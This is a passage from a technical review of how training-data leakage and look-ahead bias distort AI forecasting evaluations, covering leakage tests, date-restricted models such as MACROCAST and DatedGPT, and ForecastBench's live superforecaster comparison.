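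Full-scale training experiments also show that leakage raises scores. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed results from Hubble, a project that trained models from scratch on data containing known numbers of copies of test questions. Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points and 256 copies by about 40. The questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, so these results don't measure the effect of recency.

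### Null results and what they exclude

Zhang and Stadie then applied both ideas to released models. They first looked for a jump at each model's own cutoff by comparing its lead over MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the 90 days before the cutoff with its lead in the 90 days after. They also compared five models with GPT-5 before and after July 2025. Positive figures in the table suggest leakage. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 times the standard error. A real effect of that size would produce a significant result 80% of the time.

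| Comparison | Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at own cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Against GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
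| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | −0.088 to −0.000 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| | MiniMax-M3 | −0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of the nine estimates is significantly positive, but the tests could easily have missed effects large enough to matter. The smallest minimum detectable effect is 0.046, nearly twice the average inflation in the twin experiment. Two estimates are significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5's recency did not match that of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7.

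The designs can also miss leakage in other ways. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have learned many of the same outcomes as the models they were supposed to check, and any shared leakage cancels out. For Qwen3.5, the developer gives only 2026 as the cutoff, so questions on both sides of July 2025 may have leaked. If the leakage were equal on both sides, the comparison would not detect it. Neither method has yet produced a reliable corrected score for a leading model.

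### The jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff

The only significant sign of leakage in the forecasting tests of released models came from a cleaner comparison, which used forecasts that models had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes existed. Zhang and Stadie compared these forecasts, from GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, with forecasts they collected from GPT-5.5 after the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's lead was 0.078 larger (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) on questions that resolved in the 90 days before its cutoff of 1 December 2025 than on questions from the 90 days after it.

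This result rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, against 339 from after it. The interval comes from resampling groups of questions that share a source and month, and three months of questions from four sources give only about a dozen groups before the cutoff. With 120 days on each side, the jump was 0.061. Some of the stored forecasts were made much closer to the outcome than others, so the researchers also tried using only those made 10 to 75 days ahead. That raised the jump to 0.108 but left only 31 questions from before the cutoff.

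Testing false cutoffs, dates when no jump should occur, shows roughly how often the method raises a false alarm. One of these dates, 1 April 2026, showed a significant jump of 0.030. The largest jump at any of them was 0.048, which was still smaller than the jump at the real cutoff. Moving the assumed cutoff 30 days later gave a jump of 0.037, almost exactly what would be expected from a single jump on 1 December. Moving it 60 days earlier gave −0.017 instead of the expected 0.042, but only 18 questions remained before that assumed cutoff.

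When GPT-5.5 was compared with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, its jump was only 0.034, which was not significant. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to outcomes that those two models may also have learned. This is plausible, but the two results would also differ if the 0.078 were partly luck. The evidence favours some leakage in GPT-5.5 but does not justify adding 0.078 to its backtest scores.

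### Events that nobody could have predicted

Researchers can avoid the recency problem by asking about things that no forecaster could have known at the time. Sarkar and Vafa gave Meta's Llama 2 70B excerpts from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019. They told it to consider only information up to the date of the call and asked what risks the company would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls were held, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction about dates, it appeared in 12.2%.

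A subtler trace was the words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak", which appeared in 8.0% of the risks for 2020, but in only 2.2% when the researchers used calls from 2018 and asked about 2019. The exact term is better evidence because, as the 2.2% figure shows, a company may have sensible reasons to mention a disease outbreak in any year.

The other test used elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. Economists often treat the winner of a very close race as a matter of chance. Given biographies of the two leading candidates, Llama 2 picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, even in races with margins between 0.5% and 2%. The biographies came from the website Ballotpedia, and the published procedure doesn't include removing later career events. Some answers may therefore have come from the supplied text rather than the model's training data, which would also be leakage.

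These tests can't rule out leakage. A model that names COVID-19 in a forecast made as of 2019 has certainly used later information, but such information may also have influenced a model that never mentions the pandemic. The tests also don't give a corrected score, because how often a model mentions the pandemic doesn't measure how much leakage improved its other forecasts.

### Asking for the outcome without the news

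The lookahead-propensity test, which Gao and colleagues first circulated in December 2025, measures a model's memory separately for each forecast. They give the model a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer that it doesn't recall. The *lookahead propensity* is the total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down". On 29 July 2020, Kodak shares rose as much as 318% after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 when given only Kodak's name and that date.

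They then check whether the model's ordinary forecasts from news work better where this propensity is high, using the regression

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × propensity + β₃ × (forecast × propensity) + error,

with further terms for each company and date. A positive β₃ suggests that memory is improving the forecasts. For 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, a one-step improvement in the model's rating of the news, such as from neutral to good, went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage point higher when the propensity was zero and 0.30 point higher when it was one. In a second application, predicting company investment from earnings calls, β₃ was also positive, though only just significant (t = 2.01).

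The strongest evidence of memory is that the model's probability of "up" minus its probability of "down" helped to predict returns even though the model had seen no news. This difference helped only where the propensity was high. After the model's December 2023 cutoff, the propensity fell almost to zero.

It is less certain whether that memory affected the forecasts. Companies with heavy press coverage may have both a high propensity and share prices that respond more strongly to news, which would make β₃ positive without any leakage. Gao and colleagues point out that β₃ was no longer significant for headlines from 2024, but the propensity hardly varied that year, so the regression could not have estimated β₃ precisely. The news ratings also predicted returns in 2024, when the model could not have memorized them, so memory was not their only source of accuracy. The test can indicate that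 memory contributed to a set of forecasts, but it does not estimate how much or give a corrected score.

### Dating the reasons behind a forecast

A model that explains its forecast may reveal which later facts it used. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into single factual claims and search for the earliest date on which each one was public. A claim has leaked if that date falls after the forecast origin. To find out how much each claim matters, they rerun the model with different subsets of the claims and average how much adding the claim changes the forecast. This average is its Shapley value, φ. The leakage rate is

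sum of |φ| over leaked claims / sum of |φ| over all claims.

If an explanation has three claims with values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first has leaked, the rate is 60%.

They applied this method to 1,942 questions that had resolved before the training cutoffs of three models. When the models were only instructed to respect the date, the leakage rate was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 827 questions that resolved after all the cutoffs, the rate was 0.6% or less, so the method rarely reports leakage where none is possible. When the models could use a date-filtered web search, the rate on those later questions rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%, and this leakage must have come from the search results.

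Zhang and colleagues also built a forecasting system, TimeSPEC, that discards claims that fail the date check, searches for earlier evidence and makes a new forecast from the claims that pass. The table compares it with a simple date instruction on three tasks, using Qwen3.5-35B. Each task is scored on its own scale, where the best score is 1. Random guessing would average 0.5 on the share rankings.

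| Task | Leakage rate, instruction | Leakage rate, TimeSPEC | Score, instruction | Score, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 26.0% | 12.2% | 0.704 | 0.613 |
| Basketball players' salaries | 58.5% | 12.8% | 0.635 | 0.695 |
| US Supreme Court rulings | 11.7% | 5.9% | 0.815 | 0.818 |

They interpret the lower score on the share rankings as a correction that shows what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. The rankings do seem to have depended on later knowledge, because the score also fell, to 0.602, when the model reviewed its own reasons without searching. But TimeSPEC's 0.613 is not a corrected version of the original score, because TimeSPEC is a different forecaster with extra evidence, which is probably why its salary estimates improved. About an eighth of the weight in its share rankings also still came from leaked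 claims.

The method also covers only the reasons that a model writes down. A model given only approved claims about an airline, all public in December 2019, may still rank the airline's shares low because of what it learned about 2020.

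## Models trained only on data from before the forecast date

Statistical checks may reveal what a model learned from data published after the forecast date, but they cannot remove it. The strictest remedy is to train the model only on data that was public by that date. Economists routinely do this with small regressions, which take seconds to re-estimate. A foundation model also has to be retrained for each forecast date, which is practical only if the model is small or there are few dates.

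### How MACROCAST avoids later data

*MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) presents a time-series foundation model for monthly US economic data that takes little enough compute to retrain for each forecast origin. The paper distinguishes two ways future information can enter a pretrained model. In *temporal contamination*, the training data include the outcomes the model is later tested on. In *revision bias*, the training data include figures that were revised after the forecast date, which can happen even when the outcomes themselves are excluded. For example, a model tested on forecasts from 2005 might be trained only on periods up to 2004, but with today's figures for those periods, which include revisions nobody had in 2005.

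MACROCAST has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, the strongest rival in the test. Its first round of training uses no economic data, only about ten million artificial series that computer programs generate from trends, cycles, sudden steps, spikes and other patterns. This round takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor, and every later version starts from the resulting model.

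The second round adapts the model to the economy as it appeared at one forecast origin. Carriero and colleagues take that month's vintage from ALFRED and fit three kinds of standard model to it. A factor model summarises the co-movement of many series in a few common components. A Bayesian vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each series from recent values of all of them, with prior assumptions that keep the coefficients small. The third predicts each series from its own past. The fitted models simulate 1,200 artificial histories of the economy, each 400 months long. Another 900 histories come from cutting the vintage into blocks of two to eight years and joining them in random order. MACROCAST is then trained to forecast on random slices of these histories. The training takes nine minutes, and the whole update takes less than 45 minutes.

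The paper's abstract states that no revised value ever enters the model. This is too strong, because every vintage includes earlier revisions. Using them is not leakage, since they were already public. But MACROCAST learns mostly from heavily revised figures and then forecasts from newly released ones, which Koenig and colleagues advised against.

### The test on 123 economic series

Carriero and colleagues tested the model on FRED-MD, a database of monthly US series on output, jobs, housing, credit, interest rates and prices. They used 123 series and about 300 monthly forecast origins from August 1999 to December 2024. At each origin, every model received that month's vintage and forecast the current month and each of the next twelve. They scored the forecasts against the vintage released about six months after the month being forecast. They excluded forecasts for January to June 2020 because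 the pandemic would have dominated the averages.

The benchmark was an AR(1) model, which predicts each series from its latest value. MACROCAST had a lower root-mean-square error in roughly 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, and for 86% of the series one month ahead. The table gives each model's error divided by the AR(1) error, for the median series.

| Series | Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
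|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 123 | MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| | Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| | Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| | Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| 18 headline series | MACROCAST | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.980 | 0.996 |
| | Chronos-2 | 0.939 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

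The gains were widespread but small. For the median series, MACROCAST's error was 3% lower than the benchmark's one month ahead and 0.5% lower twelve months ahead. At the lenient 10% level, the improvement was statistically significant for more than half of the series only in forecasts for the current month and one month ahead. Some series improved much more, such as total payroll employment, for which the error was 25% lower one month ahead and 10% lower twelve months ahead.

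Leakage in the Bayesian VAR and the factor model can't explain MACROCAST's lead over them, because both were estimated on the same vintages. The way Carriero and colleagues prepared the data may explain part of it. They converted most series into changes or growth rates, and they note that this helps explain the VAR's poor forecasts of the federal funds rate. Its one-month-ahead error for that rate was 56% higher than the benchmark's.

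### Hindsight in the design

MACROCAST's training used no data from after the forecast date, but its designers worked in 2026 and knew what had happened over the previous 25 years. They acknowledge that later knowledge influenced the model in two ways. The rules for transforming each series and the list of excluded series came from work on the full revised sample, and the artificial series came from programs that other researchers had recently designed.

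Hindsight can also enter through the choice of training data. The researchers dropped some series because those series were later discontinued, which nobody could have known in 1999. They also made sure that training regularly included a handful of unusually volatile series. They deliberately put abrupt breaks and spikes in the artificial data, which a designer who had lived through 2008 and 2020 would be more likely to think important. Diebold and Rudebusch raised the same objection to the choice of components in the leading index.

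This kind of hindsight probably helps much less than having seen the outcomes. The same settings apply to every vintage, so they cannot contain the information that employment will collapse in a particular month, and a designer in 1999 would also have known about oil shocks and recessions. The rival models benefit from hindsight too, since economists showed only in 2010 that a Bayesian VAR could handle so many series. Carriero and colleagues say that they held the settings of the fine-tuning data fixed instead of tuning them, but the overall design could still have survived because it worked on this sample. Forecasts that the published version makes from now on would show whether its accuracy depends on hindsight.

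### Overlapping data in time-series foundation models

Most time-series foundation models learn from large collections of real-world time series, and developers often take their test data from the same public sources. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. One dataset on Australian electricity demand was training data for two models and supposedly unseen test data for two others.

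Such overlaps are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and shorten datasets when they republish them. One set of electricity records, for example, appears under three names in different collections. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which overlap between training and test data improved scores by more than 50%.

Future information can still leak into a model after every test series is removed from its training data, because series that respond to the same events carry information about one another. For example, a model trained on data from the German stock market crash in March 2020 has learned something about the American one. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid without being trained on any metro data. Its average error was 248 when its training data included bus, road and train ridership from the test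 period, compared with 439 when all the series ended before that period.

That was close to an ideal case for leakage, because nearly all the training series moved with the metro. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. They trained a small model on 484 series, including seven major stock indices such as Germany's DAX and the Dow Jones, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. The S&P 500 was not in the training data. The seven indices ended in December 2019 in one version and December 2020 in the other, and the extra year made up less than 1% of the training data. Up to 1 May, the average error was 190 with the extra year and 217 without it. After that, the two versions were equally accurate.

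The result comes from one crash and ten training runs, though the paper calls it unambiguous. The version with later data won eight of the ten runs, and it would do at least that well by luck about 5% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The Madrid result makes the mechanism credible, but the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown.

The proposed rule lets developers train on any data they like and makes the tester responsible for keeping training and test data separate. If T_j is the latest date in the training data of model j, a comparison should use only observations from after the latest T_j among all the models. Including one model with more recent training data than the others therefore delays the start of the test period for all of them.

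### What the comparison with Chronos-2 can show

The MACROCAST test does not meet that rule. Chronos-2 came out in 2025, after the test sample ended, so its training data may include some of the test series or other series that moved with them. Ahmed proposes calling such a result "transfer performance with unresolved exposure", meaning that it shows how well the model did on the task but not why.

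If later knowledge helped Chronos-2, it made Chronos-2 harder to beat, so MACROCAST's near-equal results across the 123 series are good evidence for MACROCAST. Chronos-2 did better on the 18 headline series at every reported horizon except one month, but the reason is unclear. Carriero and colleagues' significance tests compare each model only with the AR(1), so they do not establish whether Chronos-2 or MACROCAST is more accurate.

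The most striking case is housing, where Chronos-2's error on the median series at twelve months was 24% below the benchmark's and MACROCAST's was 8% below. Carriero and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2's broader training data may explain part of this gap. Those data could have helped by including the housing bust. But the Bayesian VAR, which had no later data, also beat MACROCAST on housing at horizons of one to six months. MACROCAST therefore missed some patterns in the data available at the time, and Chronos-2 may have found them without relying on later data.

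Later knowledge may not always improve a forecast. In a synthetic experiment, Ahmed gave a simple model inputs containing later revisions. Its average error against first releases rose from 0.98 to 1.17, because the revisions had removed reporting errors that would also affect the next release. A model pretrained on revised data could have a similar disadvantage when forecasting early figures.

### Language models trained year by year

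Text cannot be simulated from a fitted model in the same way, so a dated language model needs a large collection of documents with reliable dates. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two families of language models, each with one model for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT fills in missing words, and ChronoGPT writes text by predicting the next word. They trained the first model in each family on 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers from before 2000. Because this is very little text, ChronoBERT's training repeated it dozens of times. They made each later model by training the previous year's model further on new text.

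Two later projects used more text, but it goes back only to 2013, the first year covered by their source, a cleaned collection of web pages called FineWeb. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models, each from scratch. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) trained one larger model on text in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year.

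| Family | Parameters | Years | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 1999–2024 | 7 billion tokens to 1999, then 65 billion more |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million, later 1.5 billion | 1999–2024 | The same sources |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | About 100 billion tokens per model |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 2013–2024 | 1 trillion tokens by the last copy |

Yan and colleagues note that their dates record when a crawler collected a page, not when someone wrote it. The collection date is the right one for preventing leakage, since a page collected in 2015 was public in 2015 even if its text dates from the 1990s.

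Teaching a dated model to follow instructions is harder, because ordinary instruction data comes from modern writers or modern models. Yan and colleagues had a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turn each year's documents into about 60,000 questions and answers. They allowed only words from the source document, plus connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a program rejected any pair that broke the rule. This keeps out new names and facts, but modern models still chose the documents and questions, which is a mild form of the hindsight found in MACROCAST's design. Similarly, He and colleagues filtered their pre-2000 text with a quality classifier published in 2024.

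### Tests for later knowledge

He and colleagues checked for leaks by asking each ChronoBERT model to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. No model named a first-term president elected after its cutoff. The 2020 model gave Trump as the winner in 2024, but it also gave Trump for 2020, so it was probably repeating a familiar name.

The test has little power for the earliest model. The 1999 version answered "Roosevelt" for the 1992 election, which Bill Clinton won seven years before its cutoff. Since it missed a president its training data covered, it could also miss a later one whose name had leaked into that data.

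Yan and colleagues ran a broader check using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the words of a text. They measured it on company news headlines from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. For the 2020 model, relative perplexity began rising around its cutoff and kept rising. Models with other cutoffs showed the same pattern, as one would expect if the later text was absent from their training data. Because the measure averages over many headlines, a few misdated pages in the training data would hardly affect it.

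### What the date limit costs

Kelly and colleagues report that the 2024 copy of PIT-4B averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language comprehension, about the same as an ordinary model a quarter of its size. Google's Gemma 3 averaged 58.5% with one billion parameters and 69.2% at the same size as PIT-4B. These results are less encouraging than their conclusion that a researcher must give up "very little" performance to avoid look-ahead bias.

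The date limit is unlikely to explain that gap, because the last version of PIT-4B was trained on text up to December 2024 and Gemma 3 appeared in 2025. Differences in the amount and method of training are more likely explanations, which supports Kelly and colleagues' view that the problem is mainly one of scale. But because the two dates are so close, the comparison doesn't measure how much performance a model loses when its training data ends in 2013.

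DatedGPT gives a better indication of the effect of an earlier cutoff, since each of its models had the same amount of training. The average score on seven tests was 39.4 for the 2013 model and 41.8 for the 2024 model, so the earlier cutoff lowered the score only slightly. Both scores are low. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, both models scored between 23% and 24%, no better than guessing.

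Small models can still be good enough for a narrow task. Yan and colleagues asked DatedGPT to rate 61,290 sets of company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When the previous year's model rated each year's headlines, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference was 0.330 percentage points, about a sixth more.

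They also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which measures something else. It comes from the regression

return = β₁ × s_f + β₂ × (s_b − s_f) + error,

where s_f is the rating from the earlier model and s_b is the rating from the 2024 model. A positive β₂ means that the 2024 rating adds information to the earlier one. Later knowledge would have this effect, but so would ordinary disagreement. If both models read the news equally well and made independent mistakes, the best forecast would average the two ratings, and β₂ would be half of β₁ without any leakage. Running the regression on two models that both predate the headlines would show how much of the premium remains.

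Other results suggest a smaller bias. A study by He and colleagues found that trading results barely changed with the year of the model, and in a test by Kelly and colleagues the dated models did about as well as the final copy. Both studies fitted a separate return model to the language model's numerical representation of the news, and this step may make up for differences between language models.

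### Correcting a large model at answer time

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to get the effect of an earlier cutoff without retraining the large model. They take two copies of a small model and train one on the text to be forgotten and the other on text to be kept. Whenever the large model is about to choose its next token, the method adjusts the probabilities:

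corrected probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

P is the large model's probability for a token, p and q are the token's probabilities under the small "forget" and "retain" models, and α sets the strength of the correction. The results are rescaled to add up to one. The correction lowers the probability of tokens that are much more likely under the forget model than under the retain model, and doesn't affect tokens that are equally likely under both.

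Suppose a large model is completing a sentence about a past quarter and gives 60% to "fell" and 40% to "rose". The forget model, which was trained on the outcome, gives 80% and 20%, while the retain model gives 50% to each. With α = 1, the corrected probability of "fell" is 27%. If a large model not trained on the outcome would have given 50%, the method overcorrects, because the outcome influenced the forget model more strongly than the large one. An α of 0.29 would give 50%, but choosing that value requires already knowing that 50% is the correct target.

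Merchant and Levy first tested the method on MUSE, a benchmark for removing specific texts from a model. The method removed the chosen news articles about as well as earlier methods or better, and preserved more of the model's general ability. In a second experiment, they reduced Gemma 3's recall of company mergers it had memorised, with almost no drop in its MMLU score.

The third experiment removed old information from a model that made share recommendations for airlines. The forget model was trained on reports on Southwest and United from 2014 to 2016, and the retain model on reports from 2022 to 2024. The corrected model relied less on the airlines' former reputations. This shows that the method can change a financial judgement, but a backtest needs a model with the newer information removed and the older information kept.

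None of these experiments scored corrected forecasts against outcomes. The dated families could be used to check the correction directly, for example by correcting the 2024 DatedGPT model back to 2018 and comparing its forecasts with those of the model whose training data ends in 2018.

The method adds only about 30% to the computation when a model with 27 billion parameters uses two helpers with 4 billion each. It is also fragile, because if the small models predict a share's ticker symbol where the large model is about to write the company's name, the difference between them reflects formatting and not knowledge. The method also requires the large model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide.

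### Why a small dated model cannot stand in for a frontier model

A correct forecast by a model trained only on earlier data proves that the information needed was available at the time, but an incorrect one proves much less because the event may have been unpredictable or the model too weak. DatedGPT and PIT-4B can process only 2,048 tokens at once, roughly the length of one long news article, so neither could consider the dozens of reports that a current forecasting agent reads for a single question.

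*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests gauging look-ahead bias by comparing a dated version of ChronoGPT with an ordinary model of similar size, and calls the dated model a conservative lower bound. That is reasonable as a bound on what a forecaster without future information could have achieved, but it doesn't isolate the leakage. If a frontier model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from 2018 and a small dated model has 0.20, the difference of 0.08 combines the frontier model's greater skill with the effect of any outcomes it memorized in training, and the two scores can't separate them. Difference-in-differences wouldn't reliably separate them either, because the small model is too weak to be a good match for the frontier model.

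Training a frontier model to a past cutoff would solve this, but Merchant and Levy consider it too expensive for a backtest. They add that there may not be enough old text, because much of modern models' training data was collected only recently. The pre-2000 corpus that He and colleagues carefully selected is less than a hundredth the size of PIT-4B's.

MACROCAST avoids the difficulty because the small dated model it tests is the one a forecaster would use. Its backtest therefore measures the system's own performance, apart from any effect of hindsight on the design. Yan and colleagues offer DatedGPT as a tool for studying look-ahead bias, not as a replacement for frontier models.

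## ForecastBench and other tests on unresolved questions

Training a frontier model to a past cutoff is too expensive for a backtest, but even the newest model cannot have read about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench therefore runs regular live tests on unresolved questions. Its leaderboard is the basis for the July 2026 claim that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters.

### From question to score

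Every night a program updates a bank of questions from nine sources. Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative supply *market questions*, which people are already forecasting on those sites. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The program writes *dataset questions* by applying fixed templates to data from FRED, Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance, the statistics collection DBnomics, and ACLED, which records political violence and protests. A typical dataset question is whether a share price will be higher on some later date than on the forecast due date.

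The 2024 paper *ForecastBench* describes a two-week cycle.

1. Ten days before the deadline, the program draws a set of questions. It records a *freeze value* for each, which is the market price or the relevant figure on that day.
2. AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves too little time to answer them by hand.
3. Each team submits one probability per market question and up to eight per dataset question, for dates from seven days to ten years ahead.
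4. The program stores the forecasts and scores them every night as outcomes arrive.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes changes to the benchmark in autumn 2025. A set now has 250 questions of each type, and the overall score gives both types equal weight. New systems appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier scores are too unreliable.

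### What a recorded forecast rules out

The research group Epoch AI states that the benchmark carries "no risk of training contamination". This is true of the outcomes themselves. Future information can enter the test of the GDP question in five ways, and recording the forecast before the outcome is known blocks the three that involve the input figures, the retrieved documents and the model's weights. A team can let its system search the live web, since no page can report the result yet.

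The fourth route, the selection of questions, is only partly closed. Nobody knows a question's answer when choosing it, but the leaderboard's market scores depend on which questions have resolved so far. As in the backtests, questions that resolve long before their deadlines mostly resolve Yes. Until those deadlines pass, a system that usually gives higher probabilities than the market will look somewhat better than it is.

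The original design reduced this problem by giving open market questions a provisional score, the squared distance between the forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast. This score favors systems that copy the market. If the market stood at 30% on the due date and 35% the day before scoring, a system that copied the 30% scores 0.0025, while one that had good reasons to say 60% scores a worse 0.0625 until the question resolves.

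### Answers that change with the data

Future information can still enter through the fifth route, the version of the figure used for scoring. *ForecastBench* resolves dataset questions using the latest available data, so a revision can reverse an answer and change an old score.

Most of these questions compare two figures, so each figure needs a specified vintage. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a FRED question from the round of 26 October 2025 that asks whether the interest rate on six-month US Treasury bills will be higher on a later date than on the due date. The question gives both dates but no vintage. The latest-data rule covers the later figure, but the due-date figure could come from the same late vintage or from a copy stored in October.

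For Treasury bills the choice hardly matters, because the Federal Reserve rarely revises the rates. The same is true of most of the 36 FRED series in Murphy's sample, which include exchange rates and share indices. The choice matters more for conflict data. ACLED's *FAQs* explain that its researchers add and update events as information comes in, with no limit on how far back they go.

One ACLED question asked whether Sri Lanka would have more protests in the 30 days before a given date than its 30-day average over the 360 days before 9 November 2025. The counts below are invented to show the possible effect of a revision.

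| | First scored | After revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in the earlier 360 days | 240 | 276 |
| Average per 30 days | 20 | 23 |
| Protests in the final 30 days | 21 | 22 |

The answer is Yes under the original data, because the recent count of 21 is more than the average of 20. If both figures come from the revised data, the answer becomes No, because 22 is less than 23. If the program updates only the recent count and keeps the original average, the answer stays Yes, because 22 is more than 20. A forecaster who gave Yes a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.49 if it is No.

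Taking both figures from one vintage is safer because they are then measured the same way. Forecasters could see a stored comparison figure, but using it can give a meaningless result when an agency rescales a series, as the change of base year in the inflation study showed. Under either rule, an answer can keep changing for years. Scoring against the data as they stood at a fixed time after the resolution date, such as 60 days, would prevent that. ForecastBench publishes its resolution files with their update history, so a researcher can at least find out when an answer changed.

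Even share prices may have vintages. Murphy gives two closing prices for the food company Campbell's on 24 October 2025, $30.79 and $29.94. Yahoo may have adjusted the lower one for dividends paid later.

Entrants can also mistake the freeze value for the comparison figure. For a question about the temperature at Mont-de-Marsan in France, the freeze value was 14.4°C, from 16 October, but the comparison figure was the 11.7°C measured on 26 October.

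### The July 2026 parity result

The human forecasts in ForecastBench come from a single round in July 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters each answered at least 20 of 200 questions over nine days. *ForecastBench* reported a Brier score of 0.096 for their median forecast, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The p-values for the difference from the superforecasters were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry.

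The result came sooner than the institute had expected. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the trend in the best models' scores and projected parity for May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

Cassi was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute gives this more weight than the dataset results because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and base rates. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions and ranks systems after about ten days.

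Early leads on that board can disappear. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did in April.

Some dataset questions also need very little forecasting. In the two rounds Murphy studied, from October and November 2025, none of the 20 questions about a tenfold jump in violence or protests resolved Yes, nor did any of the 20 about new vaccines. All five about swimming records resolved Yes. On share prices, every method did about as well as guessing. On temperature questions, an earlier version of Cassi's system scored 51 on the Brier Index, while a simple count of past temperatures at the same time of year scored 59.

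As with the AIA Forecaster, a nonsignificant difference does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. To support a claim of parity, a researcher would have to choose a margin that counts as negligible and show that the difference lies within it.

By August 2026, Cassi's system led the superforecasters on market questions by 0.0047 in Brier score, after adjustment for difficulty. The published intervals for the two imply a 95% interval for the difference that runs from a Cassi lead of about 0.029 to a superforecaster lead of about 0.020. In March, the institute had put the superforecasters' overall lead over the best AI systems at 0.017. There are too few market questions to rule out a superforecaster lead of that size.

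The true uncertainty is probably greater. The tests in the 2024 paper assumed that questions were independent, but the superforecasters gave all their answers in one month, which creates the clustering problem described for backtests with few forecast dates. Their 521 results on dataset questions also come from only about 110 questions, each scored at several horizons.

The institute cautions that the results may shift as more questions resolve, that they are more consistent with parity than with superiority, and that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time".

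### Comparing forecasts made two years apart

The superforecasters and the 2026 systems answered different questions, and the difficulty of the questions has a large effect on scores. When Murphy compared 12 versions of a forecasting system on 400 questions, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and differences between versions for only 2.7%. ForecastBench therefore uses a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*:

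adjusted score = b − γ + γ̄

Here b is the forecaster's Brier score on a question, γ is the question's estimated difficulty, and γ̄ is the average difficulty across questions.

For a market question, γ is the Brier score of the market price on the due date. Suppose the market gives an event a 60% chance, a forecaster gives it 70%, and the event happens. The forecaster's score, b, is 0.09 and the market's score, γ, is 0.16, so b − γ is −0.07. The average of b − γ over many questions measures how much a forecaster improves on the market.

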